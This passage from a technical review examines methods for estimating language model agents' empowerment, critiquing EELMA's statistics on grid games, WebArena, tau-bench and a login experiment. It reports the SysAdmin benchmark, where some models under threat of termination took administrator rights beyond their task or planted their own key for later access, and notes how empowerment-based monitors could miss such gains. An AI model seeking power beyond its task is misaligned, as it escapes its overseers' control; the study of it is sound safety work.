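To test whether the estimates were useful, Garg and colleagues also gave new agents a bonus for visiting states with high estimated empowerment while learning to reach distant goals. Compared with the same agents without it, the bonus improved learning in five of nine combinations of task and dataset and made little difference in the other four. They chose the size of the bonus separately for each combination. Such a bonus works if the estimates are higher in useful states, so the result is better evidence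 that the estimates rank states correctly than that their values in bits are accurate.

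## Estimating a language model agent's empowerment from its transcripts

EELMA, Song and colleagues' estimator for language model agents, also works from recordings alone. Unlike the method of Garg and colleagues, it estimates effective empowerment. Song and colleagues presented a revised version at the 2026 machine learning conference ICML.

### How to run EELMA

The evaluator first records many runs of one agent in one environment. Each run starts from a random state with a random goal, because an agent that always has the same goal may always act the same way. To compare agents, Song and colleagues recorded 1,600 runs in a four-by-four grid world with six movable boxes and 800 runs of the Tower of Hanoi with four disks. Recording the runs of the largest open model they tested took about 24 hours for the grid world and 12 for the Tower of Hanoi on four data-centre GPUs.

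The evaluator then picks random steps from the transcripts. For each one, it takes the observation, the action and a later observation from the same run. The later observation is k steps ahead with probability (1 − γ)γ^(k−1), so the average gap is 10 steps when γ = 0.9. The paper gives 0.9 as the γ for its theoretical maximum but does not state the γ for the estimator, so anyone repeating the work has to choose one. When γ is high, the drawn step often falls past the end of a short run. With γ = 0.9, 35 per cent of draws are more than 10 steps ahead. If a draw falls past the end, the evaluator can draw again, which shortens the effective horizon, or assume that the last observation persists, which makes sense if the agent stopped at its goal.

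The step numbers in both games' prompts have to be removed before estimation, as does the goal that the Tower of Hanoi prompt shows next to the current arrangement. If the goal stays in the observation, a decisive agent's effective empowerment falls towards 0, as in the example of the three errands. The agent's written reasoning should also be kept out of the action text, because it often mentions the goal. Song and colleagues define the reasoning as part of the agent's prompt, not as part of the action.

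Next, a text encoder turns each text into an embedding, and small neural networks compute two scores. One measures how well the later observation fits the starting observation and the action together, and the other measures how well it fits the starting observation alone. Training with InfoNCE pushes both scores to be higher for the true later observation than for later observations from other runs.

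| Setting | Value in the text games |
|---|---|
| Text encoder | E5-Small-v2 |
| Size of each final representation | 32 numbers |
| Batch size | 256 |
| Training steps | About 10,000 |
| Initial learning rate | 0.0002 |
| Training time | About 4 hours on one A100 GPU |

Finally, the evaluator subtracts the score without the action from the score with it, and averages the differences over all samples, or over only those for one state or one type of action.

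The subtraction comes from *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, which rewarded an assistant with the difference between a score that includes the person's action and one that doesn't. If every reward is too high by the same amount, an assistant in a task of fixed length still learns the same behaviour, but a measurement in bits would be wrong by that amount.

### A worked example

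Suppose an agent on a shop's home page produces these three samples. The scores are invented.

| Action | Later observation | Score with action | Score without action | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Click "account" | Settings page | 3.1 | 2.2 | 0.9 |
| Click "refresh" | Home page | 1.4 | 1.5 | −0.1 |
| Click "basket" | Order form | 2.0 | 1.7 | 0.3 |

The average difference is 0.37. The scores use natural logarithms, so the evaluator divides this average by 0.693 to get 0.53 bits. The first difference means the settings page is about 2.5 times (e^0.9) as likely after a click on "account" as it is from the home page in general.

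During training, the networks divide each score by a *temperature*, a number that starts at 1 and falls as training proceeds. The published formula for the subtraction leaves out the temperature. If the temperature ends at 0.5 and the evaluator doesn't divide by it, the estimate will be half as large as it should be.

The difference for one sample can be negative even when the scores are exact, because the agent may reach a place that its action had made less likely. But with exact scores, the average over all the outcomes of an action is a Kullback–Leibler divergence, which cannot be negative. A negative average therefore comes from inaccurate scores or too few samples.

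The difference between two lower bounds is not itself a bound, so Song and colleagues are not quite right to explain negative estimates as a lower bound that happens to lie below zero. Suppose the starting observation and action together carry 5.0 bits about the later observation, and the starting observation alone carries 4.7, so the correct difference is 0.3 bits. Training could find valid lower bounds of 4.8 and 4.2, which give an estimate of 0.6 bits and are therefore too far apart. It could also find valid lower bounds of 4.5 and 4.7, which give an estimate of −0.2 bits, below the correct value.

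EELMA also subtracts the raw scores instead of the bounds, which adds another error. InfoNCE only compares different later observations for the same start and action, so the network can add 0.5 to all of those scores without changing the training loss. Song and colleagues represent these offsets with two constants and acknowledge that they may leave some bias. But the offsets can differ between starting observations and even between actions. For example, the network could add 0.5 to every score for typing a password, which would raise the estimate for that action by 0.72 bits.

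An evaluator can remove the offsets by subtracting from each score the logarithm of the average of e^score over all 256 later observations in the batch. The program already calculates this logarithm during training. Suppose that for the click on "account" it is 0.4 with the action and 0.1 without it. The corrected difference is (3.1 − 0.4) − (2.2 − 0.1) = 0.6, or 0.87 bits instead of 1.30. This is a difference between two InfoNCE estimates, so it still isn't a bound. Neither estimate can exceed 8 bits with a batch of 256. On a site with thousands of distinct pages, both could come close to 8 bits, which would hide the effect of the actions.

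### Where the variation in actions comes from

Belikov points out that an agent gets a high estimate only if its outcomes vary and its actions predict them. The variation may come from different goals, but also from confusion about what to do or from a high sampling temperature, which makes the language model pick less likely words more often.

Suppose the agent at L now has one of three equally likely errands, each of which requires a different link. It picks the right link 80 per cent of the time and each wrong one 10 per cent of the time. Overall, it clicks the three links equally often, so its effective empowerment is 1.58 bits, the same as for an agent that clicks at random. But the errand accounts for only 0.66 bits of the variation in its clicks, and the other 0.92 bits come from its mistakes.

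Confusion lowers the score if the agent can undo its actions. A confused agent may soon reverse its last step, so that step carries little information about the distant future, whereas an agent with a goal keeps going in the same direction. At L, the agent can't go back, so random clicks count fully toward the score.

To tell the sources of variation apart, the evaluator can run the agent several times from the same state with the same goal. Any remaining variation does not come from the goal, but it may still be deliberate. *Exploration and Exploitation Errors Are Measurable for Language Model Agents* describes how hard it is to distinguish exploration from the use of existing knowledge by observing actions alone, and uses specially designed grid maps to tell them apart.

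Song and colleagues write in their plain-language summary for the conference that EELMA requires no predefined tasks or goals. The estimator doesn't require them, but the transcripts it uses come from agents with goals. To compare two language models, an evaluator should use the same goals, starting states, prompt, memory and step limit for both, as well as the same γ, text encoder, number of transcripts and sampling temperature. The same temperature can produce more randomness in one model than in another, so the entropy of the actions is worth reporting too.

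Each language model needs its own estimator. If the evaluator pooled the transcripts without labels, an action could help predict the future only because it revealed which model was acting. Training each estimator several times helps show how much the results vary. Even with these steps, the two models' average estimates may cover different states, because an agent that gets stuck in a corner mostly contributes observations of that corner. The evaluator can check for this by comparing only states that both agents visited often, weighting each state equally.

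### Results in the text games

Reasoning before acting made the largest difference. In the grid world, the estimate was 0.19 bits when Song and colleagues asked the agent to reason step by step and 0.01 bits when they did not. In the Tower of Hanoi, it was 0.29 bits with reasoning and 0.09 without. The estimator's typical error for a single state was 0.056 bits in a similar grid world, so 0.01 is hard to distinguish from 0. An agent without reasoning might score this low because it repeats the same move or because it makes varied moves that achieve nothing, and measuring the entropy of its actions would distinguish the two cases.

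Letting the agent see its last three responses instead of none also raised its estimated empowerment in the Tower of Hanoi, from about 0.3 to 0.4 bits. Closed models generally had higher estimates than open ones, and GPT-4o had a higher estimate than the smaller GPT-4o mini. Among the open models, estimates rose clearly with size for Qwen2.5 but not for Gemma 3 or Llama. Across all these variations, agents with higher estimates tended to earn more reward.

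Valid moves scored higher than invalid ones, such as walking into a box, which change nothing. The difference was statistically significant in both games, but it depends on how far ahead the evaluator looks. Suppose an agent chooses evenly among four moves, three that lead to new squares and one that leaves it in place. After one step, each move has left the agent in a different square, so all four carry 2 bits. Over a longer horizon, with γ = 0.9, the invalid move mainly delays the agent by one step. If the agent then chooses afresh, and would have been in that square 5 per cent of the time anyway, the invalid move carries only 0.09 bits.

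As the puzzles grew, the agents fell further below the theoretical maximum and earned less reward. Song and colleagues suggest that people who understand the rules would have less trouble with larger puzzles. But the maximum is questionable because it comes from counting where sampled sequences of moves ended, with the moves after the first apparently random. Counting tends to give values that are too high, and more so with more states. With six possible moves and 10,000 samples, this error could be about 0.01 bits for three disks and up to 0.09 bits for five, so part of the widening gap may come from the method.

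A good player could also exceed this maximum. Suppose a perfect player starts with all four disks on one rod and has to reach a random arrangement. Its first move can put the smallest disk on either of the other two rods. Each of these moves is correct for 40 of the 80 possible goals, and the shortest routes that begin with one never share an arrangement with those that begin with the other. If the player stops at its goal, the first move therefore carries exactly 1 bit about every later arrangement, at any γ. If the player instead makes random valid moves after the first, the choice between the two first moves carries at most 0.31 bits with γ = 0.9.

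The published maximum therefore doesn't limit an agent that follows a plan. Potential empowerment, which Ji and colleagues define over whole skills, is at least 1 bit here.

Song and colleagues tested models released from 2023 to 2025, and no published study appears to have applied EELMA to newer ones. A newer model that solves these puzzles reliably could score above the published maximum, and asking it to reason first might make much less difference.

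### Asking a language model for the number

Song and colleagues tried a much easier method, showing Gemini 2.5 Flash the data and asking how much empowerment each state offers. Their prompt defined empowerment and listed how often the agent had visited each state, how many different actions it had taken there and how many different states had followed, with examples. The model returned a score from 0 to 10 and a one-sentence justification. They report that the scores were 10 to 25 times too high and conclude that the model does not distinguish diverse outcomes from control.

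But a score from 0 to 10 is not measured in bits, and the paper describes no conversion. The prompt also gives 3.25, 4.80 and 6.15 as examples of good scores. In the paraphrase experiments, the direct estimates averaged 0.134 bits in the grid world and 0.295 bits in the Tower of Hanoi, so 3.25 is about 24 times the first average and 11 times the second. The model could have produced the whole reported overestimate by giving scores close to the lowest example.

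The prompt also defines potential empowerment and reserves scores of 9 and 10 for near-complete control, which a competent player has in both games. The direct estimates measure the effective empowerment of agents that often played badly, so a correct answer to the prompt could be far above them. A fairer test would be to check whether the scores rank the states correctly, or to ask the model for the probability of each outcome after each action and calculate the bits from those.

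Such a test might still go badly. *Uncertainty Quantification in LLM Agents* (2026) says that prompting a language model to estimate mutual information is an attractive idea but does not yet have a solid theoretical foundation.

### Using token probabilities

A language model writes text in *tokens*, which are words or parts of words, and assigns a probability to each possible next token. In *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025) use these probabilities to train coding assistants. The assistant learns to write the predictable parts of a program and stop where the programmer has a real choice, which is meant to increase the programmer's empowerment rather than the assistant's.

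Their starting point is that the mutual information between the programmer's next token and the future text cannot exceed the entropy of that token. They estimate the entropy from the one token that the programmer actually wrote:

Effective empowerment ≲ −log₂ (probability of the token)

During training, the assistant learns to write the longest continuation for which this quantity, summed over its tokens, stays below a threshold η. Suppose the next four tokens have probabilities of 0.98, 0.95, 0.93 and 0.40. The sum is 0.21 bits for the first three tokens and 1.53 bits for all four. The assistant therefore learns to stop after three tokens if η = 0.32, which requires a joint probability above 0.80, and to write all four if η = 4.

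A language model, standing in for human programmers, wrote the training data, which were solutions to 4,138 programming problems. Ellis and colleagues then ran a study with 18 people, comparing an assistant trained with η = 4 to an untrained one limited to 20 tokens per suggestion. Of the participants, 78 per cent preferred the trained assistant. They accepted 8.1 per cent of its suggestions and 6.2 per cent of the untrained assistant's, and the trained assistant made 38 per cent fewer suggestions. These results are good evidence that the trained assistant learned when to stop, but they don't test whether the formula measures empowerment accurately.

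A single token gives a very noisy estimate of the entropy. If a programmer writes one token 99 per cent of the time and another 1 per cent of the time, the entropy is 0.08 bits, but the formula gives 0.01 bits for the first token and 6.64 bits for the second. The formula's average over many samples is an upper limit on the entropy, even if the language model predicts the programmer poorly, because poor predictions only raise the average.

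The larger problem is that Ellis and colleagues use the whole program text as the future state. Each new token stays in the text, so the future text always shows which token the programmer chose, and the mutual information between the two equals the entropy of the token choice. A choice between two variable names therefore counts as much as an equally uncertain choice between two algorithms. Using an agent's full history as its state causes the same problem.

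Token probabilities could still help check an EELMA estimate, because effective empowerment cannot exceed the entropy of the agent's actions. But the evaluator has to average each action's probability over goals and over samples of the agent's reasoning before calculating the entropy. For an agent at L that always completes its errand, the entropy for any single prompt is 0 bits, but the correct limit is 1.58 bits.

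## What the estimates show in web browsing and tool use

Song and colleagues also ran EELMA on WebArena, a set of self-hosted websites where agents carry out tasks such as finding the price range of a photo printer. They used four sites: GitLab, where programmers store code; a copy of the forum Reddit; a shop; and the shop's administration panel, called Shopping Admin. The agents ran on GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4o, o3 and the open model Qwen2.5-32B. At each step, an agent received a text outline of the page's elements, such as links and buttons, and reasoned before choosing an action.

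A language model wrote extra goals to make the agents' behaviour more varied. Song and colleagues used the runs with these goals to estimate empowerment but not to calculate task scores, so each agent's two results come from partly different runs. They trained each estimator three times, and the table shows the average. Discounted reward gives less credit for successes that took more steps.

| Site | Model | Tasks solved | Success rate | Discounted reward | Empowerment (bits) |
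|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GitLab | GPT-4o-mini | 20 of 180 | 11.1% | 0.032 | 0.42 |
| GitLab | GPT-4o | 26 of 180 | 14.4% | 0.063 | 0.51 |
| GitLab | o3 | 22 of 181 | 12.2% | 0.035 | 0.38 |
| Reddit | GPT-4o-mini | 5 of 106 | 4.7% | 0.015 | 0.42 |
| Reddit | GPT-4o | 15 of 106 | 14.2% | 0.054 | 0.71 |
| Reddit | o3 | 18 of 105 | 17.1% | 0.032 | 0.39 |
| Shopping Admin | GPT-4o-mini | 17 of 182 | 9.3% | 0.046 | 0.36 |
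| Shopping Admin | GPT-4o | 27 of 182 | 14.8% | 0.069 | 0.46 |
| Shopping Admin | o3 | 31 of 182 | 17.0% | 0.060 | 0.36 |
| Shopping | GPT-4o-mini | 29 of 187 | 15.5% | 0.070 | 0.50 |
| Shopping | GPT-4o | 24 of 187 | 12.8% | 0.066 | 0.69 |
| Shopping | o3 | 28 of 187 | 15.0% | 0.059 | 0.55 |

GPT-4o had the highest empowerment of these three models on every site. Its lowest estimate on each site was above the highest estimate for either of the others, so this result does not depend on randomness in training. The order of the other two is less certain. On Shopping Admin, o3 ranked above GPT-4o-mini in one training run and below it in the other two.

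The clearest mismatch between empowerment and success is on Reddit, where GPT-4o had 0.71 bits of empowerment and o3 only 0.39, although o3 solved three more tasks. The difference in tasks solved could easily be due to chance, and o3 averaged 20 steps per success compared with 14 for GPT-4o. An agent that needs more steps to reach a goal tends to have less influence per step, so a measure of single actions may well favour the faster agent.

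On Reddit, o3 solved 18 tasks and GPT-4o-mini solved 5, a gap of about three standard errors, and o3 also earned twice the discounted reward. Yet o3's empowerment was no higher, which is harder to explain. This may be because o3 was more decisive, which lowers effective empowerment and would show up as low action entropy.

### How strong the correlations are

Song and colleagues report correlations of 0.83 to 0.94 between empowerment and discounted reward on GitLab, Reddit and Shopping Admin, and a flat relationship on Shopping. The three OpenAI models in the table, with one point each, are enough to reproduce this range. The next table gives these correlations and the corresponding ones for plain success rate. Its last column gives the smallest correlation that is statistically significant at the usual 5 per cent level.

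| Data | Points | Correlation with discounted reward | Correlation with success rate | Needed for 5% level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GitLab | 3 | 0.94 | 0.84 | 0.997 |
| Reddit | 3 | 0.86 | 0.19 | 0.997 |
| Shopping Admin | 3 | 0.83 | 0.29 | 0.997 |
| Shopping | 3 | −0.11 | −0.99 | 0.997 |
| All four sites, three models | 12 | 0.43 | 0.10 | 0.59 |
| All four sites, four models | 16 | 0.39 | – | 0.50 |

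The single-site figures are linear correlations, and the last two rows are rank correlations, which compare only the order of the values. The 0.39 is Song and colleagues' own figure and includes Qwen.

With only three points, a correlation of at least 0.94 in either direction would occur about 22 per cent of the time even if empowerment and reward were unrelated, and one of at least 0.83 about 38 per cent of the time. The three high values are also not independent evidence, since all of them arise mainly because GPT-4o came first on both measures. The correlation across all 16 pairs of model and site is more informative, but it falls short of the threshold. Its rough 95 per cent confidence interval runs from −0.13 to 0.74, so the data are compatible with either a strong relationship or none.

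The relationship nearly disappears when performance is measured by plain success rate. Empowerment seems to track how quickly agents succeed more closely than how often. That isn't a fault if the evaluator cares about speed, but "predicts performance" is too broad a description.

Song and colleagues suggest that Shopping is an exception because its tasks require reasoning about prices, which could hold agents back however well they navigate. This explanation is plausible, but they proposed it after seeing the result. An easy test would be to check whether the correlation appears on Shopping tasks that don't involve prices. The exception could also be due to chance, because the three models solved 24, 28 and 29 of the 187 tasks, which hardly distinguishes them.

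The task scores also have problems. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, found that WebArena overestimates agents' performance by 5.2 per cent because of flaws in how it matches answers. Kerboua, Pesaran Zadeh and colleagues (2026), in *WebArena-Pro*, point out that WebArena does not reset its sites between tasks, so changes an agent makes during one task can affect the next. Some of the differences between pages that an empowerment estimate picks up therefore come from earlier runs, not from the agent's current choices. WebArena's 812 tasks also come from only 241 templates, so 187 tasks on one site provide less independent evidence than 187 unrelated tasks would.

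These agents also failed at more than four in five tasks on every site. Kerboua and colleagues' own benchmark has 300 new tasks on 20 sites, and the best agents, which use GPT 6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, solve 62.3 per cent of them. Among weak agents, higher empowerment may distinguish those that make progress from those that repeat the same steps. But the correlation between empowerment and success could be negative among strong agents, if those with higher empowerment try several routes instead of going straight to the right one. WebArena-Pro would be a good place to test this, since it resets each site before every task.

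### Simpler measures, and customer service

Song and colleagues compared empowerment with five measures that a program can calculate directly from the transcripts. They did this because there would be no need to train an estimator if empowerment only reflected how varied an agent's behaviour is. The table gives the rank correlation of each with discounted reward.

| Measure | What a high value means | WebArena (16 points) | τ-bench (6 points) |
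|---|---|---|---|
| Empowerment | The agent's actions predict what follows | 0.39 | 0.71 |
| Unique-state ratio | Few of the agent's steps return to an earlier state | −0.38 | 0.60 |
| State coverage | The agent saw many different states | −0.04 | −0.20 |
| Action entropy | The agent's actions varied a lot | 0.09 | −0.54 |
| Trajectory length | The agent took many steps | −0.12 | −0.54 |
| Visitation entropy | The agent spread its visits evenly over many states | 0.16 | −0.71 |

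Empowerment has the highest positive correlation in both columns, as one would hope if it measures control and not just variety. But with 16 data points, correlations of 0.39 and 0.16 are too close to tell apart. In WebArena, the unique-state ratio predicts reward about as well as empowerment, but in the opposite direction. Its correlation changes sign in τ-bench, though, so an evaluator wouldn't know in advance whether a high value was good or bad.

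τ-bench tests customer service agents, which talk to a simulated customer and use software tools to look up and change records. Song and colleagues tested three sizes of Qwen2.5 on its airline and retail tasks. In the airline tasks, models with higher empowerment did better. In the retail tasks, where the agents nearly always failed, the pattern broke down, for reasons that the next section discusses. The 0.71 pools these two opposite cases. With six points it would have to reach 0.89 to pass the 5 per cent threshold, and Song and colleagues call the τ-bench values descriptive.

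The airline result is weak support even on its own. Two unrelated rankings of three models agree perfectly by chance one time in six. The success rates were also close, ranging from 28 to 34 per cent, which would be a difference of three tasks in a set of 50.

More seriously, Zhu and colleagues found that an agent that returns only empty responses passes 38 per cent of the airline tasks. Some of these tasks are deliberately impossible, such as changing a ticket that does not allow changes, and an agent passes them on τ-bench by doing nothing. The do-nothing agent has an effective empowerment of exactly 0 but would have scored higher than all three Qwen models. A correlation with this score is therefore poor evidence that empowerment measures capability. Zhu's group has released a correction through UIUC Kang Lab's *Agentic Benchmark Checklist*, but Song and colleagues do not state which version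 of τ-bench they used.

Other results add to the doubt about what the airline scores mean. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) ran 14 language models on 50 airline tasks with the same general-purpose agent software. Claude Opus 4.1 passed 54 per cent of the tasks, o3 20 per cent and GPT-4.1 16 per cent. Small Qwen models are unlikely to be better at airline bookings than o3, so differences in the agent software or the version of the test probably account for much of the gap between their scores.

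### The login experiment

The experiment closest to the everyday idea of gaining power uses a modified version of Shopping Admin. WebArena normally logs the agent in automatically. Song and colleagues turned this off, so the agent had to find the username and password on another page and enter them before starting its task. Logging in earned no reward in itself.

GPT-4o with a memory of one step logged in during 137 of 182 runs. GPT-4o-mini with the same memory never logged in across 182 runs, and GPT-4o without memory failed in all 20 of its runs. Song and colleagues conclude that logging in required both memory and a sufficiently capable model.

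They then compared the empowerment of GPT-4o's valid and invalid attempts to type credentials. The average was 0.268 bits for valid entries and −0.094 bits for invalid ones when each run counts once. The difference is larger if every entry counts equally.

| Entry | Number of entries | Mean empowerment (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Valid username | 458 | 0.448 |
| Invalid username | 22 | 0.170 |
| Valid password | 244 | 0.210 |
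| Invalid password | 265 | −0.152 |
| All valid entries | 702 | 0.365 |
| All invalid entries | 287 | −0.127 |

The negative averages reflect estimation error. The differences between valid and invalid entries are statistically significant overall and for passwords, but not for usernames, which had only 22 invalid entries.

The method succeeded here. The estimator gave valid entries higher scores without any information about which strings were valid or that logging in mattered. Valid entries scored higher because what happens after them differs more from what usually happens.

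The score for an action depends on how far it changes the agent's future compared with the other actions the agent tends to take on that page, so it doesn't directly measure how much access the agent gained. For example, an agent at a login form might type the right password in some fixed share of attempts and try again after each failure. The right password opens the panel, where the agent stays. If we track only whether the agent is at the form or in the panel, and set γ = 0.9, the exact scores are as follows.

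| Share of attempts with the right password | Score for the right password | Score for a wrong password |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.14 bits | 0.06 bits |
| 99% | 0.001 bits | 0.53 bits |

The first row resembles the experiment, where 48 per cent of GPT-4o's password entries were valid. The second row describes a more reliable agent. The right password gives it the same access, but the score for entering that password falls almost to 0 because this agent nearly always logs in, while the rare mistake now scores high. A monitor built on these scores would therefore become worse at detecting logins as agents became better at logging in.

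The username results also suggest that the score reflects something other than access. Valid usernames scored more than twice as high as valid passwords, even though a username gives no access until the agent adds the password. The high username score is easier to explain if typing a username mainly reveals that the agent is about to log in. The page already shows this by the time the agent types the password, so the password reveals less. Song and colleagues instead stress that scores differ more between valid and invalid passwords than between valid and invalid usernames, which fits their view that the password is the critical step.

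To work as an alarm, the score would also have to be clearly higher for actions like logging in than for ordinary browsing. In the normal version of Shopping Admin, GPT-4o averaged 0.46 bits over all its actions, more than the 0.268 bits for valid credentials. The figures come from different set-ups and may not be directly comparable, but an evaluator would still want to know how many harmless clicks score as high as a login before relying on a threshold.

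A check that takes much less compute than EELMA might separate valid from invalid entries just as well. *Productive State-Space Exploration for Multi-turn RL in LLM Agents* (2026) trains agents in the simulated shop WebShop with a penalty for steps that lead to a page they have already seen. An impossible action in WebShop returns the same page, so the penalty applies without any estimate of mutual information. Similarly, a failed login typically returns the agent to the login form. Comparing EELMA with this check would show how much the estimator adds.

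To measure the access itself, the evaluator should compare results before and after login, for example by testing the same written goals with and without the administrator's account.

The experiment also cannot show whether GPT-4o wanted access for anything beyond its task. The task required it to log in, and its instructions gave the address of the page with the passwords, so an agent that wanted only to finish the task would have done the same. The access was therefore expected, although Song and colleagues' conference summary describes the method as highlighting moments when an agent gains "unexpected access".

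### Capability, power and the tendency to seek it

*Scaling Empowerment Estimation of a Language Model Agent* is the project's original plan, written in the winter of 2024–25 for MATS, a research training programme in AI safety. The aim was to measure the power of language model agents, then study power-seeking and train agents to do less of it. The published experiments instead mostly test whether agents with higher empowerment are better at tasks.

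Capability is a property of the agent, while power, at least as POWER and potential empowerment define it, is a property of the situation. Belikov makes this explicit for potential empowerment, which depends on the state, the available actions and how the world responds, but not on the agent's policy. In WebArena, all the models had the same sites, permissions and actions, so they had the same potential empowerment when they started from the same page. Differences between models on the same site can only reflect what the models did.

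Even a strong correlation with task success across models would thus support effective empowerment only as a measure of capability. To validate it as a measure of power, an evaluator would have to hold the agent fixed and change its situation. For example, GPT-4o could attempt the same goals in Shopping Admin with a read-only account and with a full one. A higher estimate for the full account would be evidence that effective empowerment measures power. Comparing the existing results across sites does not help, because nobody has independently ranked sites such as GitLab and Reddit by how much power they offer.

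*Active Inference* (2026) draws a finer distinction between what the environment makes possible, what the agent believes is possible and what the agent can actually do. It calls the last "true empowerment" and says this has no operational definition yet. True empowerment is arguably what a safety evaluator most wants to know, but effective empowerment can miss it because the recorded agent may have had no reason to do everything it could.

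A tendency to seek power is different again, and measuring it requires a standard for how much power a task needs. *SysAdmin* (Azarm, Wei and Nambiar, 2026) tests language models as administrators of a Linux computer in an isolated environment. Each task has a minimum level of necessary access, and a model counts as seeking power only if it goes beyond that level. In one task, the model has to create a user called "auditor" who can read the system's logs. It would be flagged if it also gave itself permanent administrator rights. Whether the model completes the task does not affect the result.

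Azarm and colleagues tested seven models on a total of 2,800 tasks. In some conditions, they warned the model that it would be terminated if it passed fewer than 70 per cent of its tests. Language models judged the transcripts but flagged too much, so the researchers used human labels to correct the results. The corrected rate of power-seeking ranged from 0 to about 5 per cent across models. The judges detected power-seeking every time the researchers explicitly prompted models to seek power, so a failure to detect obvious cases does not explain the low rates.

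By this standard, GPT-4o's login in Shopping Admin would not count as power-seeking, because the task required it. In a test like SysAdmin, judges decide whether an agent took more access than it needed. Comparing POWER or potential empowerment before and after the agent gained that access could also show how much the access was worth.

EELMA is not well suited to detecting power that a model has gained but not used, because it estimates effective empowerment. In another example from Azarm and colleagues, a model configures remote logins and adds its own key so that it can return later as administrator. If it never uses the key during the recorded runs, its later actions and their effects may look the same as before. Its effective empowerment could then stay almost unchanged while its potential empowerment rose sharply.

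### Later work on web, coding and tool agents

No published study appears to have repeated the WebArena or τ-bench measurements with other agents. *Learning to Zoom Efficiently with a Contrastive Curriculum* (2026) argues that empowerment cannot be applied directly to language models as a training objective, because they are trained without a model of how the environment responds. This is a reasonable objection to using empowerment as a ready-made reward, but it is less of a problem for measurement, since EELMA learns from transcripts how the environment responds. In coding, the closest work is still by Ellis and colleagues, who study the programmer's empowerment.

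The data for a better test already exist. *Divergent Paths* (2026) uses τ²-bench, a successor to τ-bench that adds customer support for phone and internet service, to learn which steps in a transcript predict success. Its data include 10,000 runs from each of three models, with 50 runs on each of 200 tasks. Depending on the model, between 94 and 123 of the tasks had both successful and failed runs.

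The repeated runs would let an evaluator separate the effect of different goals from other variation in an agent's choices. With 200 tasks, the evaluator could also correlate empowerment with success across tasks for a single model, instead of relying on three or four models per site.

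## Errors that inflate or hide empowerment, and tests for them

An empowerment estimate can be well above zero when the agent controls nothing, or close to zero when it controls a great deal. Comparing estimates with task success rarely shows which error has occurred, so evaluators need more specific tests.

### Noise in small samples

Suppose a page has four buttons that all reload it, and every reload shows one of 100 adverts at random. The advert doesn't help anyone guess which button the agent pressed, so the true mutual information between button and advert is 0. Bastankhah and colleagues prove more generally that a feature changing independently of the agent's actions adds nothing to the mutual information between the agent's skills and the future. But in a finite sample, some adverts follow one button more often than another by chance, so an estimate calculated from counts comes out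 above 0.

Bâ (2026), in *Bias-Corrected Estimators for Joint Entropy, Conditional Entropy, and Mutual Information*, works out the size of the error. An entropy calculated from counts is too low on average, by about (k − 1)/(2N) natural units for k categories and N samples. Mutual information equals H(A) + H(S′) − H(A, S′), where the last term is the entropy of the action–outcome pairs. There are more possible pairs than actions or outcomes, so the subtracted term is the most underestimated and the result is too high. With A possible actions and S possible outcomes,

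Bias ≈ (A − 1)(S − 1)/(2N ln 2) bits

For the page with adverts and 2,000 samples, this error is 3 × 99/(4,000 × 0.693), or about 0.11 bits. With only four adverts, it would be 0.003 bits. Irrelevant details don't change the true value, but they increase the error by adding distinct outcomes.

N is the number of visits to one starting state, which can be much smaller than the number of recorded steps. If 2,000 steps cover 50 states evenly, each state has 40 visits. With four actions and ten possible outcomes per state, the error is about half a bit.

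The error matters most when the true value is small. Bâ simulates an insurance portfolio in which a driver's age group carries 0.014 bits of information about the severity of claims. With 100 drivers, the estimate is too high by about 0.043 bits, three times the true value. Subtracting the formula's result brings the average estimate close to the true value.

The same correction can fail on a website, because the formula assumes that every action can lead to every outcome. At L, each of the three links always leads to its own page. With 100 visits, the uncorrected estimate averages about 1.57 bits, and the correction lowers it to 1.54, further from the true 1.58. The formula is also inaccurate when outcomes rarely repeat. If R prints a new order number on each of 300 visits, the count-based estimate is 1.58 bits too high, and the formula removes only 1.44.

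A shuffle test doesn't depend on this formula. *fastMI* (2022), which presents a fast estimator, describes the general procedure. The evaluator keeps the outcomes in order, shuffles the actions at random and estimates the mutual information again. Repeating this many times shows what the estimator gives when actions and outcomes are unrelated. On the page with adverts, 95 per cent of the shuffled estimates would be below about 0.12 bits, so an unshuffled estimate of 0.14 bits would be evidence of control, but one of 0.11 bits would not.

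The evaluator has to shuffle actions within each starting state. Suppose an agent always clicks left on one page and right on another. Its actions never vary within a page, so the count-based estimate is 0, and shuffling within pages leaves it at 0. Shuffling across pages would give each page a mixture of both actions, which would make the shuffled estimates too high to serve as a baseline. If every state occurs only once, shuffling within states changes nothing, so the evaluator first has to group similar states.

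Repeated visits to a page within a run can also make the error larger than the formula predicts. Suppose 50 runs each pass through the same page four times, and within each run the agent always clicks the same link and reaches the same outcome. The 200 samples then contain no more information than 50, and the error is four times what the formula gives for N = 200. Shuffling all 200 actions separately would ignore this repetition and could make chance look like control. Using one visit per run avoids the problem. Dependence between steps is not always this harmful. *Estimating the Directed Information and Testing for Causality* (2015) shows that for successive states of a Markov chain, the estimate has the usual error distribution when the true information is zero. That result concerns neighbouring steps and does not cover samples that share an outcome.

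For a neural estimator like EELMA, the evaluator should train a new network on each shuffled dataset, because training can also pick up chance patterns. Nineteen shuffles are enough for a test at the 5 per cent level, since if the agent had no real control, the estimate from the unshuffled data would be the highest of the 20 only one time in 20. At four hours per training run, the 19 runs take 76 hours on one GPU.

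Re-estimating from half the data is a quicker check. The error in the formula is proportional to 1/N, so if the estimate falls by 0.1 bits when the data doubles, about 0.1 bits of error probably remain. Song and colleagues report that their estimates stabilise at roughly half of the full dataset. This suggests that their small-sample error is small, but the estimates could still be wrong for other reasons.

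### Errors in a learned model

A learned model of the environment can miss control that the agent really has. *Latent-Predictive Empowerment* (Levy, Allievi and Konidaris, 2024) tested several methods in highly random environments. In one, the agent moves within a room and, after every move, lands at the corresponding point of one of four rooms at random, so it controls its position within the room but not which room it is in. In another, it moves across a coloured QR code whose pixels all change after each action. Harder versions add an object that the agent can carry or push.

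The agent learned a set of skills using either the true simulator or a model learned from experience. Levy and colleagues then measured how much information the skill carried about the agent's final state. The table gives their averages over five training runs, converted to bits.

| World | True simulator | Learned model |
|---|---|---|
| Four rooms | 7.4 | 2.3 |
| Four rooms with an object | 12.6 | 3.5 |
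| QR code | 5.0 | 1.2 |
| QR code with an object | 8.7 | 2.3 |
| Car on a hill, no randomness | 8.8 | 6.3 |

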